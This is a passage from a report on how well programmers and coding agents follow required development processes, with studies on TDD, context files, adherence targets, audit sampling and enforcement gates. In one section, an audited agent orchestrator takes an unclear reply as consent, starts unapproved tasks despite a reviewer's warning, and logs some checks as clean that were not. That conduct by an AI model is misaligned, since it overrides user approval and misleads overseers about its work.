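The negative figures in the first two rows mean that shorter and steadier cycles were associated with better quality. Only those two correlations were significant. When the researchers combined the four parts in statistical models, short, steady cycles were associated with better quality and productivity, while the order of test and code had no important influence. Refactoring was associated with worse results, perhaps because programmers were adding new code while they refactored.

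Suppose one programmer writes a test and then spends 40 minutes on a large block of code. Another writes code for four minutes, adds a test for it, and repeats this ten times. The first programmer has a sequencing score of 100% and the second 0%, but these results suggest that the second is more likely to produce a correct program.

The study doesn't prove that short cycles cause better software, because nobody assigned the cycle lengths. A skilled programmer may finish each step quickly and also make fewer mistakes. A hard task may lengthen the cycles and lower the quality. The evidence on strict TDD is also limited, since in three-quarters of the sessions fewer than half of the cycles were test-first. Because participants were told to write tests in every session, the results don't support skipping tests altogether.

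### Review and later defects

The evidence for code review comes from larger projects and concerns defects that appeared after release. In Qt, VTK and ITK, McIntosh and colleagues compared each component's review coverage and participation with its number of post-release defects, adjusting for other predictors of defects such as size and complexity. They estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects, and those with low review participation had up to five.

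These are upper estimates, so a typical component with patchy review would have fewer additional defects. Still, the result for participation suggests that satisfying a review rule with rubber-stamp approvals leaves more defects in the software.

This study, too, was observational. Teams may skip review for code that is riskier from the start, such as the experimental serial-port components in Qt. The adjustments reduce that problem but can't remove it.

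### Agents with and without a context file

With agents, researchers can run the same task with and without the written instructions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four pairings of an agent and a model. They built 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such instructions in a context file. The agents worked with that file, with an agent-generated one, and with none. Another 300 tasks came from SWE-bench, a widely used set of real GitHub problems, and for these only generated files were available. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

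| Context file | Tasks | Change in tasks solved | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300 | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | 138 | −2.0 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4 points | 0.21 | About +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The p-value implies that the true effect of the developers' files could be anywhere from about one point worse to six points better.

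The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. Instructions to use a particular tool resemble the build-and-run rules that Voria and colleagues found agents followed most often, so this doesn't show that agents follow every kind of rule. But the files did lead the agents to do extra work, which solved few additional problems, if any.

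The experiment tested whole files, which mix required steps with descriptions of the code. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to specific instructions that agents can't find elsewhere in the repository. They did not measure whether the files made the code more secure or efficient, and all their tasks were in Python, which models already know well.

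*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness either, for two agents on three Python repositories, though it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the context did cut wasted runs of the full test suite, so a file can save work even if it doesn't improve the result.

### A benchmark for discipline

In *RigorBench*, Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) scored both how agents worked and whether they succeeded. They ran four harnesses on 100 tasks, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each run seven scores between 0 and 1 and combined them in a weighted sum, using weights from a survey of ten senior engineers. The table compares a basic harness with Agent-Rigor, which makes the agent plan before it edits any code.

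| Component | Weight | Basic harness | Agent-Rigor | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan and following it | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.090 |
| Writing tests that cover the task | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| Recovering from errors efficiently | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.014 |
| Stopping when a task is impossible or unclear | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Keeping the code working between steps | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.001 |
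| Putting enough checks in each test | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.006 |
| Opening few irrelevant files | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.130 |

Agent-Rigor's process score was 33% higher than the basic harness's, and its outcome score was 30% higher (0.83 versus 0.64). More than two-thirds of the process gain came from planning. Testing barely improved, so better testing probably doesn't explain the better outcomes.

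The other two harnesses, Superpowers and Agent-Skills, also had better outcomes (0.70 and 0.72) than the basic one, but almost the same process scores. So a harness can improve outcomes without raising this measure of discipline.

Within each harness, the more disciplined runs were hardly more likely to succeed. The correlation between discipline and success was 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the basic harness, and neither was significant. With about 100 runs per harness, the true correlation for Agent-Rigor could still be as high as about 0.3. Madiraju and Madiraju suggest that discipline mainly prevents disastrous failures and that differences in task difficulty obscure its effect on single runs. That could be right, but the harnesses differ in many other ways, and four harnesses are too few to tell which difference matters. Running Agent-Rigor with and without its planning phase would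 be a better test.

The two researchers disclose that they also develop Agent-Rigor. Their benchmark gives credit for a plan file, and their harness forces the agent to write one, so they acknowledge that part of the process gain is built into the comparison. They chose the tasks and scoring rules themselves, though they fixed both before running Agent-Rigor. The result is promising, but it remains preliminary until someone without a stake in the harness repeats the experiment.

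### Which steps change the result

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* compares its strict TDD instructions with seven other approaches, such as finding the root cause before editing or studying the whole code base first. One model tried 500 SWE-bench problems with each approach. The eight approaches together solved 305 problems, more than any of them solved alone, while eight attempts without an assigned approach together solved 234.

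The paper gives no separate result for TDD, but it shows that no single approach solved every problem the others did. That is a reason to doubt that requiring one approach everywhere would produce the best results. However, a team couldn't collect all 305 solutions, because picking the right one for each problem required knowing the answer.

Other experiments in the paper tested individual steps. In one, the model audited its own solution up to three times and revised it if it found a fault. It solved 184 problems and used more than four times as many steps as a run with one attempt and no audits, which solved 189. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. A log would show that the agent reviewed its work every time, but the reviews did not increase the number of problems it solved.

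In another check, the system ran the agent's test twice, once with the proposed fix and once without it. If the test passed both times, it had not detected the bug, and the system gave the fix no credit. The full system solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 47.4% without the second run.

A programmer using TDD confirms that a test can fail by running it before writing the code. Here the system confirmed it after writing the fix, by temporarily removing the fix. That fits the finding that the order of test and code mattered little among professionals. The valuable part of writing the test first may be the proof that it can fail, which a programmer can also get after writing the code.

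The content of the tests mattered too. Before the researchers trained the model to write better tests, its median test contained no assertions, the lines that compare actual results with expected ones. After training, the median was 11. When the original model wrote the fixes and the trained model only tested them, the success rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

### What outcome tests miss

A defender of mandated processes can reply that these studies mostly measure whether a program works when it is finished, while a process also helps the people who maintain the program, inspect it or answer for its failures.

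Shared knowledge is one such benefit. Sadowski and colleagues report that Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. A program can pass every test and still be so tangled that only its author can safely change it. The experiments with Oulu students would not have detected this, because they did not measure how well the students had organised the code.

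Auditability is another reason to follow the process. If a bank has to show who approved a change to its payment software, a missing approval is a problem even if the change was perfect. An auditor can learn who took responsibility even from an approval given without review, but not whether that person found the change safe.

Protection against rare failures is the hardest benefit to measure. The value of a check depends on:

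saving per change = chance of a failure × share of failures the check stops × cost of a failure

Suppose one change in 1,000 causes a failure costing $200,000, and a required check stops half of these failures. The check saves $100 per change on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs $30 per change. But in a trial of 100 changes without the check, there is a 90% chance that no such failure would occur, and the check would look like a waste of money. A trial would need about 3,000 changes to have a 95% chance of including even one of these failures. The studies of TDD had between 18 and 82 results, and the developer-written context files were tested on only 138 tasks.

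So a null result on ordinary tasks is a poor reason to abolish a safety check. That doesn't mean every required step is worth keeping, since people could defend almost any step by saying it prevents a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A team can look for evidence before a disaster by inspecting changes that skipped the step, as Zazworka and colleagues did in the aerospace project. If the team finds only harmless changes, such as edited comments, it has good reason to narrow the rule.

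## What adherence rate to demand

A team that keeps a required step must also decide how often an agent may miss it. The team could require agents to follow the step as often as people do, more often than people do, or nearly always, or it could set the rate by how much harm a violation does.

### Matching people or beating them

British regulators face a similar choice with self-driving cars. *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act, requires the government to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on applying it, describes three standards that the Law Commissions had considered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents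 to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

The average driver is a weak standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. An average adherence rate for developers has the same problem. The students in Bari wrote the test first in 28% of their cycles, and an agent that only matched them would follow TDD poorly.

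Still, it may be reasonable to ask agents only to match people. A team that has lived with a certain rate of skipped reviews for years has in effect accepted the risk, and it seems arbitrary to hold agents to a rule that everyone else ignores. But the team may have accepted that rate only because nobody measured it, and for most rules there is no known human rate to match.

The consultation proposes that self-driving cars should drive as well as a careful and competent driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered this unambitious for machines that never get tired. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that asking for more could delay cars that would make the roads safer. The Dutch vehicle authority defines such a driver more concretely, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The equivalent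 in software might be a developer who knows the rule, has time to follow it, and has the team's trust to review other people's work.

### Near-perfect adherence

Near-perfect adherence is a reasonable demand for steps that a program can run or enforce by itself, because software normally does what its programmers tell it to do. An agent that reads a written rule is much less predictable. Some recent models never made an unverified change in 960 conversations, but Claude Opus 5 failed to add a trivial comment in more than a fifth of sessions.

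Near-perfection can also cost more than it is worth. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, warns that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. In its example, raising the share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 to a service that earns $1 million, so the company should not spend more than that on the improvement. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes the same approach, calls 100% reliability the wrong target for nearly everything except devices such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

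A skipped step can do more lasting damage than a failed request, which a user can often repeat. Google makes a similar distinction. If an address book sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers should fix it quickly, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, they should consider shutting down the whole service until they have fixed the fault. A single target for both failures would be too strict for missing pictures or too lax for exposed contacts.

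### Small failure rates add up

A rate that sounds high for one step can be low for a whole process. Suppose a process has five required steps, and an agent does each of them 95% of the time. If its misses are independent, the chance that it does all five is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

An agent that completes each of five required steps 95% of the time will miss at least one step in about 23% of tasks, if the misses are independent. To complete all five in 95% of tasks, it would have to complete each one about 99% of the time.

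The misses may not be independent, but the agent still completes the whole process between 75% and 95% of the time. The rate is 75% if no two misses ever fall on the same task, and 95% if they all fall on the same tasks.

With more steps, the assumption that misses are independent matters a great deal. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28% of tasks, but it would have done so in fewer than 1% if its misses had been independent. Its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, although some tasks also had fewer applicable checks. A team should therefore measure the rate for whole tasks directly instead of calculating it from the rates for single steps.

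The number of tasks matters too. If a company's developers make 200 changes a week and skip a required review on 10% of them, while its agents make 2,000 and skip it on 2%, the agents skip 40 reviews a week and the developers skip 20.

| | Changes a week | Violation rate | Violations a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Agents | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

The agents are five times as reliable per change, but they produce twice as many unreviewed changes. To produce no more than the developers do, they would need a violation rate of 1%:

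highest rate for agents = human rate × (human volume ÷ agent volume)

A defender of the agents could object that the company gets ten times as much work with only twice as many violations. That trade is reasonable if the harm is minor, such as untidy code, but less so if each unreviewed change could expose customers' data, because the company's higher output doesn't help a customer whose data leaks.

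### Setting the rate by the harm

The remaining standard takes both volume and harm into account:

expected loss = volume × violation rate × chance of escaping detection × cost

Volume is the number of opportunities in a period. The cost is the average for a violation that nobody catches in time, including the many that turn out to be harmless. If a team decides how much loss it can accept, it can rearrange the formula to find the highest tolerable violation rate:

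highest violation rate = acceptable loss ÷ (volume × chance of escaping detection × cost)

This invented example applies it to a rule about code formatting and a rule that someone must approve each release to customers.

| | Formatting | Release approval |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities a week | 2,000 | 100 |
| Chance that a violation escapes detection | 50% | 20% |
| Average cost of an undetected violation | $2 | $5,000 |
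| Acceptable loss a week | $100 | $100 |
| Highest violation rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Adherence target | 95% | 99.9% |

The $5,000 could mean that one undetected violation in 40 causes a $200,000 failure. If the team also applied the 95% target to releases, it would lose an average of $5,000 a week.

A team can also reduce the loss without improving the agent's adherence. If a later check cut the chance that an unapproved release escapes detection from 20% to 2%, the tolerable violation rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The check has to be separate from the agent, because a reviewer that runs on the same model may miss what the agent missed.

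The team has to guess most of the inputs to this standard. The cost of a violation is especially uncertain because the links between adherence and quality are weak or unmeasured for most rules. If the true cost of an undetected release violation were $50,000, the target would be 99.99%. Averages can also mislead when one failure could ruin the company, because a business that can afford a thousand losses of $5,000 over many years may not survive a single loss of $5 million. If a law requires the step, the team can't excuse violations by showing that they cost little.

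But even rough guesses show which rules need strict targets. The same formula applies to people, so a team doesn't need to decide in advance whether to hold agents to a stricter standard. Agents will get a stricter target only if they make more changes, or if their violations are harder to catch or do more harm.

### What auditors tolerate

Financial auditors have worked with such targets for decades. A company might require a manager to approve every payment. Auditors call this requirement a control and a payment without approval a deviation, which is much like a violation of an engineering process. They check a sample of payments to decide whether the control works well enough to rely on.

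*AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, lets auditors rely on a control that isn't always followed. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control might tolerate a deviation rate of 5% or less. One who has other evidence, or plans to rely on the control less, might tolerate 10% or more. The standard allows this because a payment without a recorded approval may still be legitimate, so errors in the accounts should be rarer than deviations.

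PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires auditors to test a control directly. They can't conclude that it works just because the accounts contain no errors. Likewise, a software team can't assume that its agents have been getting approvals just because it has had no outages.

The auditors' method resembles the expected-loss formula. An appendix to AS 2315 multiplies the chance that an account contains a serious error by the chances that the company's controls, the auditor's broad comparisons and the detailed tests would all fail to catch it. Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% overall risk and assumes that an error is certain to arise. If the controls miss half of such errors and the comparisons miss 30% of the rest, the detailed tests may miss up to a third:

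0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33

The regulator warns that this is a planning aid and leaves out some factors.

Auditors also treat several controls as one when preventing an error requires all of them. It makes sense to judge a process the same way if it fails when any step is missing. Auditors consider why deviations happened too, because one deliberate deviation can be more worrying than several careless ones.

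Software teams should be cautious about copying the 5% figure. An auditor combines many related tests to judge whether the accounts are right overall, but an agent can do all its damage with a single faulty release. At 100 releases a week, a 5% violation rate means five unapproved releases.

### How many opportunities a test needs

A target is useful only if the team can tell whether an agent meets it. Suppose an agent really breaks a rule at a rate *p*, and each opportunity is independent. The chance that it gets through *n* opportunities without a violation is:

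(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a clean record would be very unlikely at a violation rate of 5%, then a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. For 95% confidence, the chance of a clean record at that rate must be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

So the team needs 59 opportunities without a violation. Replacing 0.95 with 0.99 gives 299 opportunities for a violation rate below 1%. A rate below 0.1%, as in the release example, takes 2,995. Dividing three by the number of clean opportunities gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the violation rate.

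Auditors use nearly the same numbers. PCAOB gives 60 items without a deviation as enough to support a deviation rate below 5%. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which guides audits of US government bodies, sets a minimum of 58, which gives almost exactly 95% confidence. It also allows 32 items at 80% confidence if the auditor has already found the relevant controls effective. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the US accounting institute's sampling guide, puts the upper limit on the deviation rate at 1.5% after 200 items without a deviation and 1.0% after 300. A single deviation among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%.

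A small test that allows no violations can reject a good agent. GAO gives these sample sizes for a 5% tolerable rate at 90% confidence. The last column shows how often an agent with a true violation rate of 1% would pass.

| Opportunities tested | Violations allowed | Chance that the 1% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 64% |
| 158 | 4 | 98% |

Both tests are about equally good at catching an agent that breaks the rule 5% of the time, but the larger test is much less likely to fail the better agent.

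The team has to choose the sample size before it sees the results. If it tests 45 opportunities, finds a violation and keeps testing more until the numbers look acceptable, the stated confidence no longer holds. GAO tells auditors not to extend a failed sample and then judge it by the same table. It also tells them to count missing evidence as a deviation if they can't check the item another way, but to replace an item if the control doesn't apply to it. Under the same policy, an agent with no record of running the tests would fail that check.

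At 100 releases a week, collecting 2,995 opportunities would take about 30 weeks, and the agent's model might change in that time. For a rule this important, checking every release makes more sense than sampling. Auditors similarly examine the largest amounts in an account one by one.

### Why repeated runs count for less

These calculations assume that every opportunity gives new information. If a team runs the same agent ten times on one task, it may learn little from the last nine runs that it didn't learn from the first.

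Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty in the average score, about three times as large. An analyst who ignored them would in effect overstate the amount of data about ninefold. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

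The formula that gives the effective number of independent forecasters also gives a rough figure for opportunities that come in groups:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (opportunities per group − 1) × correlation)

The correlation ranges from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose an agent does 30 tasks ten times each and never breaks the rule in those 300 runs.

| Correlation between runs of one task | Effective number | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
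|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

When a test finds no violations, all the results are the same, so the team can't estimate the correlation from them and has to use earlier data or make a cautious assumption. The team will usually learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones. In an example by Miller, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but more repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total.

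Tasks from one repository may also form a group, since they share files and conventions. Agents tend to follow a rule either always or never, so each rule needs its own target and test. Spreading 59 opportunities across 20 rules tests each rule only about three times. An agent that breaks a rule a third of the time has about a 30% chance of getting through three opportunities without a violation. Testing each of the 20 rules 59 times would take 1,180 opportunities.

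GAO gives similar advice about organisations with several offices. Auditors may draw one sample if all the offices use the same controls under central oversight, but they need separate samples if the offices work differently. By the same reasoning, a result for one model in one harness shouldn't count as evidence about another pairing.

### A fair human baseline

A target based on the harm that violations cause doesn't require a human baseline, but a baseline can show whether the target is realistic and whether agents would be an improvement on human developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists some basic details that a report should give about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's.

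A baseline for process adherence needs more detail, because small differences in the conditions can change whether someone follows a rule.

| What should match | What the researchers should record |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The request, the starting code, the tools available and the number of tasks per person or agent |
| Rules | The exact wording, the exemptions, and which instruction wins if two conflict |
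| Notice | Where the rule appeared, when, how often, and whether the person or agent opened it |
| Pressure | Time limits, rewards, penalties, urgent wording, and whether stopping to ask for help was allowed |
| Instrument | The events logged, the formula for the rate, and how graders settled unclear cases |

Equal notice can be hard to arrange because an employee may have read a rule six months ago, while an agent may get it at the start of every session. Researchers could give both the rule just before the task to compare how well they follow it, then test both with the rule in its usual place to see how often they find it. They shouldn't average the two results together.

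Pressure can't be identical either, because only people give up free time to meet a deadline. Researchers can at least give people and agents the same deadline and the same way to report that a task is impossible, then repeat the tasks without the deadline. They should also log any AI tools that people use, because otherwise agents may have done much of the human group's work.

Giving people and agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer. If the same tasks are hard for both, comparing scores task by task removes some of the random variation. By Miller's formula, this method halves the variance of the difference when the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

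Even so, a good baseline would require a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% adherence, researchers would need about 430 independent opportunities from each group. People have consistent habits too, so ten tasks by one developer don't count as ten independent observations. If the correlation between one person's tasks were 0.3, the study would need about 160 developers doing ten tasks each, though matching tasks could reduce that number. The TDD experiments with logged work had about 30 participants. A team that required agents to beat people by five percentage points would therefore struggle to show that they did, but it could test an absolute limit of 5% non-adherence with 59 well-chosen opportunities.

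## Ways of enforcing a process, and which suit people and agents

To reach an adherence target, a team can write the rule down, remind people and agents of it, check finished work, block work that skips a step, or give part of the job to someone else. The table shows these five methods, from weakest to strongest, applied to an invented rule that developers must run the tests before merging a change.

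| Design | Input | Check | On failure | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A line in CONTRIBUTING.md or AGENTS.md | None | Nothing | Readers can miss, forget or override it |
| Reminder or feedback | A message during the work or after a mistake | For feedback, whether the log shows a test run | The worker gets another chance | The worker can ignore it, and a faulty checker sends wrong messages |
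| Check after the fact | The record of finished work | Whether the tests ran before the merge | Someone repairs or reverses the change | The harm may already have happened |
| Gate | The test results for this version | Whether the tests passed | The merge waits | The tests may be worthless |
| Separation of duties | Results from a server the author can't alter, and a second person's approval | Who did each step | The merge waits for the other party | The other party may approve without looking |

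A stronger design leaves the worker less choice. It also costs more to set up and copes less well with situations that nobody foresaw.

### Written instructions

Agents do respond to written instructions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot study in which Qu and co-workers gave Claude Code harmless tasks in 76 paired scenarios. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt ended by stating what was and wasn't in scope, but it did in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

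Developers often try to improve adherence by shortening or rearranging the context file. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether this works in 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The file required the "@tracked" comment used in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment. Agents without the file never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions.

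McMillan changed one feature of the layout at a time and counted the share of functions that had the comment.

| Feature | Versions | Adherence, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
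| Conflicting rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A second analysis found evidence that length and conflict make no difference. For position and number of files, the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points.

McMillan's conflicting rule had no effect, which is surprising because Saebo and colleagues found that agents often abandoned a rule when code comments argued against it. The kind of argument may explain the difference. McMillan's conflicting rule only asked for tidy functions without comments, while many of the effective comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiment appealed to security or privacy.

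The task affected adherence much more than the layout did. Adherence was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of adherence also tended to fall during a session, by about 5.6% for each additional function. At a steady decline, an agent with an 80% chance of following the rule in its first function would have about a 69% chance in its eleventh.

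The decline wasn't steady, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so another experiment should test it. If that experiment finds the same pattern, a team would probably gain more by splitting long jobs into shorter sessions than by moving a rule to the top of the file.

### Reminders and feedback

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, feedback about a specific mistake worked much better than a general reminder, but a team needs a way to produce accurate feedback on ordinary work.

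*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Washington that turns the rules in a context file into small programs. For example, the file for Visual Studio Code forbids the command "npm run compile", so ContextCov blocks that command before it runs and shows the agent the rule and the approved alternative. Other programs look for forbidden patterns in the code or files in the wrong folder. If a rule needs judgement, such as whether one component is interfering with another's data, a language model assesses the change and can only issue a warning.

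Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on 300 problems from 12 Python repositories. The agent had the context file in all three conditions. In two of them it also got up to five rounds of feedback, either from another model that reviewed its work or from ContextCov's programs.

| | File only | File and a reviewing model | File and ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
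| Solved the problem | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average rounds of feedback | None | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time spent producing feedback | None | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |

The 88.3% probably overstates the benefit, because the programs that gave the feedback also did the scoring. An agent that satisfied a faulty program would count as compliant. Human annotators examined 384 violations that the programs had reported in existing code and agreed with 83%. A language model wrote the context files from the projects' documentation and settings, so the rules may have been easier to check than those in files developers write themselves.

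The 50.3% is harder to trust. For that group, the paper reports the same number of clean results (151 of 300) and the same average number of violations whether the programs or the reviewing model judged the work. The two measures may have been mixed up, so this figure is weak evidence that feedback from a model makes adherence worse.

The agents solved more problems with ContextCov than without it (p = 0.031), but the net gain came entirely from two of the 12 repositories. In Pylint, the repository with the most checks, they solved three of six problems with the file alone and none with ContextCov. Six problems are too few to show that the checks hindered the agents.

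ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly. If a file says "Use pnpm", a package manager, ContextCov blocks three others throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm by rewriting the rule, whereas undetected violations build up. Strictness seems reasonable for an agent, which can report the problem and carry on with other work, but people who get many false alarms may start to ignore the accurate ones too.

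There is less evidence about feedback for people, apart from the small improvement in Hannover.

### Checks after the fact

Checks on finished work don't slow anyone down, so they suit mistakes that are easy to reverse. How well they work depends on who runs them and whether anyone has to act on the results.

Abdo and Brom, of the Federal Institute of Brasília, audited a workflow they had designed for Claude Code, in which the agent largely checked itself. In September and October 2026, they used it on nine pieces of work in seven projects, including programs, books and the paper about the audit. Nearly all the responses in the surviving transcripts came from Claude Opus 5.

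The work passed through six stages, from recording the main decisions to archiving the result, and the user had to approve each document before the next stage began. The agent worked in separate sessions with different roles:

- A reviewer compared each document with a fixed list of defects.
- An executor carried out one task at a time and could change only the files listed for it.
- An orchestrator assigned the tasks and, after each group of them, compared the project's files with an earlier inventory.

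The orchestrator was supposed to stop work if it found a change that wasn't declared in any task. But almost all of these controls were instructions to the same model they were meant to restrain.

The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped because of them in four. A program that synchronised the files with cloud storage caused six of the 11. In three, the orchestrator had changed files at the researchers' request or with their permission, and in one, a testing command had rebuilt some files. Only one came from the executor, which had run an extra syntax check on its own initiative. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

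A case from one of the books shows the difference between detecting a problem and preventing it. The orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. It took an unclear reply as consent to replace them and added four tasks to the approved plan. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved these tasks, but the orchestrator edited and started them within two minutes. The researchers later objected and had the replacement reversed.

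The researchers also broke their own process. The plan for that book allowed changes only through tasks, but they edited the text online while the agent was working on it.

The audit can't show how many violations the controls prevented, because Abdo and Brom had no comparison without them. They were also the workflow's only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis. Many of the changes were harmless, so stopping only four times in 11 is less serious than it sounds. The audit does show that an agent allowed to decide whether a stop rule applies will often decide to continue. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the check and impose the stop, though they haven't tested this.

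### Why strict enforcement failed with programmers

Researchers tried to make software enforce whole development processes long before coding agents existed. Cugola and Ghezzi's *Software Processes* traces the idea to a 1987 speech by Leon Osterweil, who argued that a team should describe its process in a programming language so that a computer could run it.

Researchers then built many process-centred environments, such as Marvel, Merlin and SPADE. Each used a model of the process that listed the activities, the documents, people's roles and the order of work. Software called a process engine ran the model and compared it with what people did. Depending on the environment, the engine could wait for requests, prompt people to do the next step, force them to follow the model, or do the step for them.

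Some of these ideas survived in tools for managing versions of code, but no process-centred environment came into widespread use. Cugola and Ghezzi blame designers who treated people as unreliable and tried to specify every detail in advance. Software projects constantly produce unplanned situations, and an environment that allowed only planned actions couldn't handle them. Cugola (1998) writes in *Tolerating Deviations in Process Support Systems Via Flexible Enactment of Process Models* that these systems often became more of an obstacle than a help in such situations.

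In Cugola and Ghezzi's example, a developer has to delete a document at a stage when the process model doesn't allow it, so the developer leaves the environment and deletes the file directly. Strict enforcement has failed to prevent the deviation and has also hidden it from the engine, whose later guidance may be wrong because its record no longer matches the project.

*How To Deal With Deviations During Process Model Enactment* (Cugola, Di Nitto and Ghezzi, 1995) argued that the prescribed process and the real one inevitably diverge. The paper's prototype, SENTINEL, let people take certain steps even when the model's conditions for them weren't met. It recorded the deviation and continued to support their work. It suspended work only if the deviation broke one of a few rules that always had to hold, and then helped the team find out which information the deviation might have affected.

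This explanation of the failure is plausible, but it comes from people who were building a more flexible alternative. Fuggetta and Di Nitto (2014), in *Software Process*, also conclude that the process languages of the 1990s were too complex and rigid. This isn't independent confirmation, because all of these researchers worked at the Politecnico di Milano and Di Nitto had helped develop SENTINEL. The problem also outlasted the early environments. *Deviation Management during Process Execution*, a later follow-up, says that the tools could still do little about a deviation except ignore or forbid it.

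### Protected branches and emergency exceptions

Programmers have accepted a narrower kind of gate, the protected branch. A branch is a separate line of development in a repository, and protecting the main one lets a team set conditions for every merge into it. Developers can still work in any order before merging. This is close to Cugola and Ghezzi's recommendation to enforce a few important constraints and leave the rest to the developers.

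A merge gate checks the proposed change, its approvals and the results of automatic checks, and blocks the merge if anything required is missing. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can also make an approval lapse if the branch that the change will merge into has changed since the review. But GitHub accepts a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful", so passing the gate doesn't prove that every test ran.

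These gates often have exceptions. By default, GitHub's restrictions don't apply to a repository's administrators, according to Spectral's *Ensure branch protection rules are enforced for administrators*. GitHub's *Allow bypassing required pull requests* (2021) announced that administrators could also exempt chosen people and teams, for example to let an automatic process make changes without a pull request. A team that wants no exceptions can choose the "do not allow bypassing" option described in GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*.

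Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* acknowledges that protected branches can slow down urgent changes, and advises developers to allow time for reviews when they plan their work. That advice doesn't help during an outage at night, when the only available engineer has a fix and nobody else is awake to review it. A permanent exemption would let that engineer merge the fix, but the review rule would then be only a written instruction for them, even when there is no emergency.

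SENTINEL suggests a compromise. The engineer could merge the fix by declaring an emergency and giving a reason, and a colleague would have to review it the next day. The team would also have a record of its exceptions. If exceptions became frequent, the team could find out whether people were abusing them or the rule was unworkable.

### A gate that requires a failing test

Test-driven development is hard to enforce with a protected branch, because the code and its test may both be finished by the time of the merge. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces it while the agent works. The language model can't write to the project's files. It submits proposed changes to an engine, which is ordinary software that either saves or rejects them.

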